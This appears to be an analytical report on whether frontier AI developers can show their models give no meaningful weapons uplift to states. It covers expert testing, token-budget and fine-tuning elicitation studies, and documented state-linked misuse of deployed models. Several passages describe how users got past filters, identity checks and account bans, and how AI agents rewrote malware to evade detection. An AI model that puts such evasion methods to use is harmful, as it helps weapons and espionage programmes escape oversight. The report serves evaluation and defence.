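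| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | About as good as a junior specialist with one to two years' experience |
| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
| 3 | Like consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare insights, like those of a world-leading expert |

The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic notes that no expert in its tests has rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert. This fits its verdict, because CB-2 is about replacing such experts. But a score of 2 may already be worrying for a programme that has some specialists and lacks others.

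A panel of three chemists is also too small to settle much. If one of the two who gave favourable scores had agreed with the third, the median would have fallen from about 3 to 0. The large gap between their scores may reflect how each expert used the model as much as the model itself. If so, a developer worried about states should look at the highest scores, since a state needs only some of its staff to be good at using the model.

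When the crop exercise was repeated with five biologists, the two specialist teams scored marginally higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which helped run the exercise, concluded that the model largely closed the gap in expertise, though specialists still noticed technical problems that it missed. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

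In another exercise, members of Anthropic's STEM fellowship tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed a lot to the design work, but the plans were only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and logistics. The fellows also found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

The verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 arguably depends too heavily on a few people's impressions, even if it is correct. More experts would make it more reliable. New automated tests of the steps where weapons projects tend to get stuck would also help, since the two automated tests for CB-2 were the same ones Anthropic had used in June. Human graders are also slow, which will be a growing problem if new models keep arriving every few months.

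Outside assessment would help too. Outsiders helped to run and grade the crop exercise, but Anthropic's own staff weigh all the evidence, and under the process the company described in June, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. An independent assessor who could see the unpublished results and question the testers could say whether the results justify the verdict. The assessor still couldn't rule out that a state team would do better.

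A state may also be able to steal a more capable model than the one described in a system card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic had an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and its staff used it heavily. Anthropic assesses internal models in its risk reports, but a reader who relies on the latest public test result may have a result for the wrong model.

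### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's highest threshold for biological and chemical risk, called Critical, also concerns help to skilled people. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human intervention. The first condition suits states better than CB-2 does, because it can be met even when the expert does much of the work. But the word "enable" may exclude a top-tier state whose scientists could already develop such a threat and would only do it sooner with the model's help.

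In 2025 OpenAI found that its o3 and o4-mini models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Such help falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold because the threat isn't new, but it could still be useful to a programme trying to make an established weapon. To test for Critical, OpenAI would have to watch experts attempt something new with a model's help. Like Anthropic, it would struggle to find enough experts and to check whether their designs would work.

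### A practice network for cyberattacks

Testers can let a model attempt a whole cyberattack, because they can build a network for it to break into. The UK AI Security Institute has a practice network, or cyber range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Such a test is much closer to the real activity than having a model write a plan for a biological weapon, and testers can see whether the attack worked instead of judging whether a plan would work.

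Completing all 32 steps is hard because a failure at any step can end the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a failure would finish only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. A model that regularly completes the range must therefore be very reliable or good at recovering from its mistakes. Either ability would be useful to a state that wants to run many operations at once.

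Completing an attack on a cyber range would not show that the model can do what a state's best operators do. The range's designers made sure an attack was possible, but a real network may have no way in that the model can find. Real defenders may also notice the intruder and respond. State operators often need to stay hidden for months, which a practice attack may not test. A leading intelligence service could presumably complete such a range already, so the model might mainly help it attack more targets with the same staff. To measure that, testers would need to compare how many operations a skilled team can run with and without the model.

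A failure on the range is also weak evidence that the model can't help a state, because a professional can do the step that stopped the model and let it continue. For skilled users, the number of steps that need a person is more informative than whether the model finishes alone.

Developers have found inability claims hard to maintain in this field too. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, and the company relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 safe to release. In August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported.

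### Tests by governments

Governments can run some tests that companies can't. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that governments know more than it does about the plans and intentions of threat actors, and said it had benefited from voluntary testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

The clearest example is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024 to test models for nuclear and radiological risks. As of the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic ran no tests of its own for these risks and did not publish the NNSA's results. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information.

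This arrangement helps because the NNSA's experts know which parts of weapon design are hard and can recognise a dangerous answer that a company's staff might think harmless. A government with a large nuclear arsenal can probably judge better than anyone else whether a model can give out dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Answers about biological weapons are harder to judge, because the United States ended its offensive programme decades ago and has fewer people with first-hand experience of making such weapons.

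Anthropic says the results help it and the NNSA develop safety measures. Outsiders can see that testing took place, but not which tasks the experts set, how long they spent, or how well the model did. Anthropic also mentioned the British and American institutes' chemical weapons analysis in the Claude Opus 4 card without giving their findings. Its 2026 policy no longer includes a nuclear threshold, so the public has no stated standard to compare with any nuclear result.

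To accept a claim based on these tests, the public has to trust the company's account of what the government told it, and the company has to trust the government's summary of tests it may not have seen in full. Both may be reliable, but outsiders can't check for ordinary testing mistakes, such as a poor choice of tasks or too little elicitation. These mistakes matter more when the tests find no danger than when they find some. If the NNSA found that a model gave dangerous help, the developer could add safeguards without knowing exactly what the experts had found, but if it found nothing, the developer would need to know how hard the experts had tried before treating the result as evidence of inability.

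Agencies could publish some of this without revealing weapons information. They could give the number of testers and their hours, confirm that they had tested versions without safeguards and fine-tuned them, and say what result would have counted as dangerous. If they recorded that standard before testing, they couldn't adjust it afterwards. Reviewers with security clearances, perhaps from an allied government, could read the full results and publish a judgement on whether the tests were adequate. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but the reviewers would have less reason than the testers to defend the tests.

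A record of past verdicts would also help. If an agency passed ten models and then warned about the eleventh, outsiders would at least know that its tests could produce a warning. If it passed every model, they couldn't tell whether the models were safe or the tests were too easy.

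## How test results change with more money, data and time

Testers can partly check whether they tried hard enough by keeping the model fixed, adding money, data or time, and measuring how much the score changes. If it barely changes, a state's extra resources may not help much either. If it keeps rising, a state could probably get more from the model than the testers did. The published experiments of this kind used neither secret files nor weapons laboratories, but they are the closest public evidence of how much those extra resources would help.

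### Better software around the same model

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% on a benchmark for exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a project called Naptime achieved this with the same model by changing its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. With several attempts at each task, the model reached 100%.

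Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a success. If each attempt had an independent 71% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time, and four would more than 99% of the time. A hacker can usually tell quickly whether an exploit works, but a biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to sort good designs from bad ones.

The jump in scores doesn't measure the gap between good testers and a state. The first score may be low because the test gave the model poor tools, and testers have since learned from such cases.

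### Bigger budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with higher caps. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security firm Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

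The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, a tester who goes from 10 million tokens to 80 million gains nine points, and has to reach 640 million to gain nine more. That is a small gain for so many tokens when a tester has hundreds of tasks to run, but a state may need to succeed at only one task.

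AISI paid about $10 on average for a single attempt, and always less than $60. A hobbyist with $1,000, the budget at the bottom of RAND's scale, could pay for about a hundred attempts. Much of the gain from bigger budgets is therefore available to any serious user, and testers can find it themselves by spending more. A state's advantage is scale, since $10 million would buy a million attempts, far more than in any evaluation AISI describes.

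AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about two hours to about 14. It also made the past year's progress look about 60% steeper.

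Longer tasks take more tokens, even in the successful attempts that use the fewest, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's 32-step practice network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Work that takes a person a week would take a model billions of tokens. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving when it reached the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on its practice networks. A test with that limit can't show whether a model could do a week's hacking, and a week is a short job for a state. The tokens would also be cheap, at about $200 per billion at the average price AISI paid.

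Testers sometimes keep a token cap low on purpose. AISI found that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. A low cap is sensible for comparing models, but a developer would be misusing the resulting figure by citing it as evidence of inability.

### Where extra computing helps less

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond hacking and tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, kept rising well past the usual budget. But AISI reports that every model's score on HealthBench, which tests answers in medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget.

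Mathematics is only an analogy for weapons work. A computer can check a FrontierMath answer quickly, so a model can try one approach after another and learn which worked. AISI finds that extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, and may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Hacking resembles mathematics in this respect, but laboratory biology mostly doesn't, because a result can take weeks and a failed experiment may not reveal what went wrong.

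McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effect of feedback by running every task on five of the benchmarks both with and without telling the model whether its answers were right. Feedback mattered most where it could guide a continued search, as it did on a set of expert-level questions and on software repairs. A weapons programme's laboratories could provide this kind of feedback. When a biology score stops rising, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may lack feedback on which of its ideas failed. A company can't safely test weapon designs to find out which explanation is right, but a weapons programme can, though slowly.

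McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. They suggest that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about people with less money. If a developer publishes only one score at one budget, readers cannot tell which of these actors it describes.

### Training a model for the worst case

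A state that holds a model's weights can also retrain it. Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how much retraining would add to the model's capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger from how often the model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of danger once someone can train the refusals away.

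The team assumed an adversary that had skilled machine learning staff, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods. After a first round of training, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

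The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Even so, the model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking training made little difference. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other techniques the team tried added more than four percentage points. No version could complete any of the five practice networks unaided.

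OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which for biology means meaningful help to novices. Comparing the open model with o3 was useful for deciding whether the open model would help novices, but much less useful for deciding whether it would help states. OpenAI had already found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, so a model slightly weaker than o3 could still help a weapons programme.

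The hacking result is better evidence for an inability claim about states. OpenAI's engineers know as much about training models as almost anyone, and they spent heavily for a small gain. Few states could expect to train the model more skilfully.

A state might have better data, though. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of real attacks on previously unknown flaws. A state's private collection might contain such examples. They also used simple tools, and think that further training on biology texts might add knowledge that their method could not. They found that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had seen about twice as much of certain biology data but did no better on biology than its general ability would predict. This suggests that more of the same public data would not bring quick gains, but it doesn't show what unpublished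 laboratory records would add.

Repeated attempts could also make up for some of the model's weakness. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group that searches public software for flaws on its own machines. On a live system, needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden.

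### What the reviewers were asked

The research organisation METR, SecureBio and the safety researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's testing method as outsiders. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. For example, it added training data on laboratory protocols and a new test whose answers were not online. It declined to apply stronger scaffolding to every test because it expected little further gain. Yet OpenAI writes that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

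METR (2025) concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed METR's six most urgent recommendations. METR still wanted OpenAI to publish the criteria it uses to decide that a model has reached High. OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them with METR. Without them, an outsider can't tell how close the retrained model came to High.

The review doesn't settle whether OpenAI matched a state's data and staff. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge the risk from anyone with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. A state with its own laboratories would also be out of scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before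 publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### A long campaign and a long test

A test usually consists of separate attempts, each starting with no memory of the others, whereas people in a weapons programme remember what failed last month. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared these two ways of working in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four AI agents (models that use tools and work in many steps) up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 problems, such as making software run faster, where a better solution may always exist.

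The baseline for a long session was to start afresh many times and keep the best result. Suppose one team makes *n* fresh attempts and another makes *m*, using the same method. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team has the best one with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Ten attempts therefore beat one 10 times out of 11. This formula gives the chance that the team with more attempts wins, but not by how much, so it can't show whether ten times the budget would take a model past a danger threshold.

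At first the agents improved faster than this, because they could build on their own work. Their progress slowed as sessions went on, until fresh attempts would have been a better use of the tokens. In a comparison on programming contests, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem in a way that current agents don't.

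This partly supports the developer's side. If a model works alone, longer sessions bring smaller and smaller gains, so a large test may already capture much of what one session can produce. But a state's scientists could learn from each session and restart the model with better instructions. Liu and colleagues didn't test such mixed teams, but they did find that on one puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than either one long session or ten short ones. A state programme could take years to find the best way to use a model, which testers with only a few weeks may have to guess.

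People also develop new techniques over time, and they can apply these to old weights. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it would fully reassess a model after six months of such improvements, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold. The previous interval was three months, which Anthropic found too short for thorough testing. If someone has already stolen a copy of the weights, a later reassessment cannot stop them from applying new techniques to it.

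Models go out of date quickly, which limits this problem. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a state with old stolen weights would often do better to download a newer model than to keep improving its old one. It might still keep the old model if it had retrained it on its own data. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A programme could therefore keep several models and use each for what it does best. A test of a single new model would miss any gain from combining them.

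### Whether the gap is closing

GPT-4 Turbo needed purpose-built scaffolding to reach 71%. In OpenAI's study a year later, extra scaffolding added a few points at most. The newer models AISI tested made large gains with simple scaffolding and more tokens. These results fit Barnett and Thiergart's tentative prediction that future models would need less special tooling, but the tasks and models differ too much between studies to confirm it.

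If the prediction is right, evaluators could match much of a state's effort by buying more tokens, but they could not match its data, laboratories or years of work this way. Better testing may therefore close more of the gap for hacking, which relies heavily on computing, than for biological weapons.

### How large a margin would have to be

Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for what testers miss, but don't say how conservative. Anthropic's original policy had a "6× buffer", which the company replaced in October 2024 with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the science of evaluations "is not currently mature enough" for anyone to say with confidence how big the buffer should be. That is fair, but a developer that clears a model still accepts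 some margin, even if it doesn't give a number.

One way to choose a number is to use the largest jump on record. Percentages are awkward for this because they stop at 100, so it helps to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%, its odds rose about 47-fold, from about 0.05 to about 2.4. The same 47-fold rise in odds would change other scores as follows.

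| Testers' score | Score after the same rise in odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 32% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 92% |

A developer who considered a score of 50% dangerous could then clear only models that scored about 2% or less. This margin would be far too large if the testers had already used good scaffolding. It could also be too small, because repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 100%. The score rose so much because the first test was weak, so the increase is a poor guide to how much better a state would do than careful testers.

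A more promising method is to test the model at several budgets and see whether its performance levels off. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that makes a test informative by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. In its hacking tests, 20 times the tokens gave about seven times the time horizon. If the next twentyfold increase did the same, a billion tokens would give a horizon of about 98 hours, or more than two working weeks. The gains may well shrink before then, as they did for the agents that Liu and colleagues studied. Testers can find out by paying for longer runs. If performance has levelled off, the developer has a good argument that a state couldn't get much further by spending more on computing alone.

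Testers could retrain a model on a quarter of their specialised data, then half, then all of it, to see whether the score is still rising. They could vary the hours of expert help in the same way. But separate experiments wouldn't show how the gains combine. If more computing, more data and more expert help each tripled the odds of success, the total gain could range from threefold, if they all fixed the same weakness, to 27-fold, if their effects multiplied, or even higher if each made the others more useful. To measure the combined gain, testers would need to increase all three together at least once.

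None of this covers kinds of data that testers don't have, such as the results of old weapons tests. A government with such data could retrain a model on it and tell the developer only how much the score rose. Another state's data might be better or worse, so the figure would be an uncertain guide to what that state could achieve, but it would give the developer a measured starting point for its margin.

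## What state-linked users did with deployed models, and what controls caught

A company that runs a model as a service can look at what its users did with it, while testers can only guess what a state would do. Some companies publish threat intelligence reports on misuse they have detected and tried to stop. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases include Russian espionage, Chinese military research and five biology projects, some of them with state support.

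Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such use is. Except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities, they all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic says, as it did in June, that it can't give an assurance that its newest models won't meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous biology. It therefore relies more on deployment controls, and the cases give some idea of how well those controls work.

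### Five biology projects

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Link to a state | What the controls did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Work planned at a military research institute | Filters blocked the first requests, but Claude later edited some research outputs |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | None specified, only a "credible institutional context" | Filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
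| Immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | State-associated laboratory | Filters did not block it |
| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | State-supported research programme | Filters let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly described as medical research | National public research programme | Filters let most of it through |

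The chikungunya researchers used a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In May 2026 a filter blocked their request for help with a grant application. But when Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to another company's model, so the researchers may have got help anyway. Anthropic later saw signs that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

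The amount of help varied widely. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the model's contribution mainly clerical. For the orthopoxvirus project, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, which might take a scientist weeks. The proposal focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone funded it or whether specialists thought it was good.

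Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some could also have had harmful uses, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

### Whether it was weapons work

Experts disagree about what these projects were for. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Weber read the report before its release and called the findings chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He wants companies to give only trusted researchers access to such capabilities, and to deny access to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea.

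Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is more cautious. He thinks nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). All the pathogens already cause disease somewhere in the world, and armed forces study such diseases to protect their troops. The researchers' efforts to hide who they were could be a sign of secret weapons work, but scientists in a country blocked from using the models might do the same just to get the best tools. To judge a project, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and affiliations, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

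Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Governments fund much ordinary science, so public funding is weak evidence of a link to a weapons programme, and Anthropic reports a military link for only one of the five projects. Nothing Anthropic published shows that any of the projects meets the US State Department's definition of a biological warfare programme. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm. Volz reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, though he found such work at a military institution concerning.

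Even a full transcript might not show whether a user's work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a similar programme today could describe the work honestly to a model and still mislead the company that runs it.

The purpose matters less for an inability claim, because a weapons programme could use the same help with hypotheses and experimental designs. The cases are some evidence that skilled scientists find models useful, but they don't show how much the models sped up or improved the science.

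### State-linked hacking

The evidence linking users to states is stronger for hacking. Anthropic considers the methods and targets of one group, which it labels GTG-20006, consistent with Russian state espionage. It says this fits public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to research targets, build tools, carry out parts of its break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it went undetected.

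Russia has many skilled hackers, so this case counts against the argument that a state with its own experts has little use for a model. But the model mostly helped with speed and scale. Anthropic says none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. Under the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, a state that was already top-tier and only ran more attacks would show no uplift, so a developer making an inability claim could count this use as harmless.

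Anthropic describes a second group, GTG-10007, as Chinese-speaking operators who ran a sustained espionage operation against about fifty organisations. One of the group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Its connection to the Chinese state is less certain. Two members were undergraduates, and Anthropic says the group focused its hands-on break-ins on victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. But it also collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. If two students and their colleagues could do this with ordinary Claude models, a state could presumably do it on a larger scale.

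In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to a lone activist, and free software reproduced much of it. A state's secret elicitation methods may therefore not stay secret for long. But anyone who tested a model before November 2025 would have had to work out this method themselves.

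In July 2026, Microsoft Threat Intelligence published a report on one of the methods the Russian group used to steal data. The report supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily its view of who was responsible.

### What weapons engineers used models for

Anthropic has also reported conventional weapons cases, which thresholds for biological or cyber weapons don't cover. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. Volz identifies the group from context as the Iran-backed Houthi militia. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

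This case fits the conjecture that moderately resourced programmes gain the most, since the group had hardware and some expertise but used a model for engineering work it may not have had the staff to do. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group ended up with a working weapon.

A user in China, linked to research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, built software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mentions an Iran-linked user who had Claude develop recommendations for targeting US naval forces. Military users in several countries therefore seem to find these models useful, at least for writing software and analysing information.

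### Copying a model through its answers

A state can also benefit from a deployed model indirectly, through distillation, in which a developer trains another model to imitate a strong model's answers. This is a normal technique when the strong model's owner agrees. Anthropic says seven Chinese companies did it covertly to Claude after February 2026, and it gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 |
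|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they overstate some of the gaps. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Alibaba about 1.6 million. The counts also don't measure how much the copies improved.

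Anthropic reports that its own research found that a model trained on such answers can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. It says this happens because general reasoning carries over to other tasks. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. If this is right, a company can block every dangerous request and still let other developers copy much of what makes its model dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, though, and gives few details of the research. It notes that OpenAI and Google have raised the same problem.

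Anthropic's account does not show that the Chinese government ordered the copying. But several of these companies publish their models' weights, so any state could download the capabilities those models gained from Claude. Distillation therefore narrows a restricted model's advantage over open ones.

The copying also makes it harder to tell which states choose to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One customer who unknowingly used Claude this way was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, and another worked with data from a Russian defence agency.

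### Users whom a company never sees

Threat reports cover only the users a company caught. If Anthropic found half of the relevant projects in its 30-day search, there were about 70, and if it found a tenth, there were about 350. Outsiders have no basis for choosing between these figures, and the company may not have one either.

Companies could estimate how many cases they miss the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one detection method finds 40 suspicious projects, a second finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The first method caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If the methods are independent, the first also caught about 40% of all suspicious projects, which suggests a total of about 100. The true total would tend to be higher, because a project that evades one method is probably more likely to evade the other. Even so, the estimate would give readers more information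 than a list of cases does.

The most secretive programmes are the least likely to appear in the records. Anyone who uses an American company's service risks revealing their work to that company, and Anthropic says researchers do inadvertently disclose secrets this way. A careful weapons programme would have good reason to run an open or stolen model on its own computers. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences already ran a second model privately alongside Claude. If use of its service falls, a company can't tell whether states have lost interest or moved elsewhere.

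Uplift is also hard to measure from these records because there is no comparison group. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it can't rerun the Russian operation without Claude. The fact that people used the model doesn't show that the gains were large, since a subscription costs so little that a small benefit would justify it. The considerable trouble some users took to get around the rules is stronger evidence of large gains.

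### Checks on identity and location

A provider can keep some states out by refusing to serve certain countries and checking who its customers are. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

These checks work best when the account holder is the person using the model. The orthopoxvirus request came from an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in all five biology cases Anthropic suspected government or military ties in a banned country, deliberate concealment of location or identity, or both. These users had reached Claude despite the checks.

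Regional blocks also exclude many people who pose no danger. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the five cases could have involved legitimate researchers seeking the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. If many harmless scientists hide their location, a hidden location is weaker evidence of weapons work.

### Filters

Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They are probably the strongest control against clearly forbidden requests, as the first two biology cases suggest. They can also discourage copying. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but Anthropic says its safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

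Filters did much less in the other three biology cases. Two of these were toxin projects involving experts and novel compounds, but Anthropic had designed its biology filter to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. A stricter filter would have stopped more of this work, along with a lot of medical research that looks the same. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate benefit from harm in such cases, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

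A control argument about states has a serious problem, because a weapons scientist who asks a sensible technical question looks much like any other scientist. To tell them apart, a provider needs to know who the user is, and states are good at supplying false identities.

### Monitoring and bans

A provider that monitors its service can look for patterns across many conversations, including ones that a filter allowed. This works better than filtering for detecting state programmes, because their individual requests may be harmless. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers and draft emails, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. Each request was mundane, but together they looked like an attempt to get around export controls.

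But monitoring is usually slower than filtering, and it needs stored records. Anthropic says it needs to retain at least some data to identify misuse in biology, which may conflict with customers' wish for privacy. The company disrupted the Russian espionage group after the group had already taken mail records from at least eight organisations, so "disrupted" doesn't mean that the company prevented the harm.

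Providers can ban the accounts they find. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban all of them at once. But the operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform returned within days, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

A ban disrupts the user's access more when the provider detects new accounts quickly. Suppose a provider needs 30 days to find each new account and the user needs three days to replace it. The user then has access for 30 of every 33 days, or 91% of the time. If the provider finds accounts in three days, this falls to 50%. The user also keeps anything they learned before the ban. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so it kept the toolkit after the ban.

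Bans still hinder states somewhat by interrupting long projects and making staff spend time regaining access. They may also push a programme towards weaker models, as filters did in the bird flu case. How much protection this gives depends on how much weaker the next available model is.

### Eleven months without filters

A control can also fail because the developer forgot to apply it everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses contractors from outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Its blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million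 exchanges.

The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the people who review suspicious conversations saw none of this traffic. Anthropic had left vetting to the vendors, many of which could not reliably have screened out even the less capable attackers its policy is concerned with. Anthropic says a hostile person could probably have been hired.

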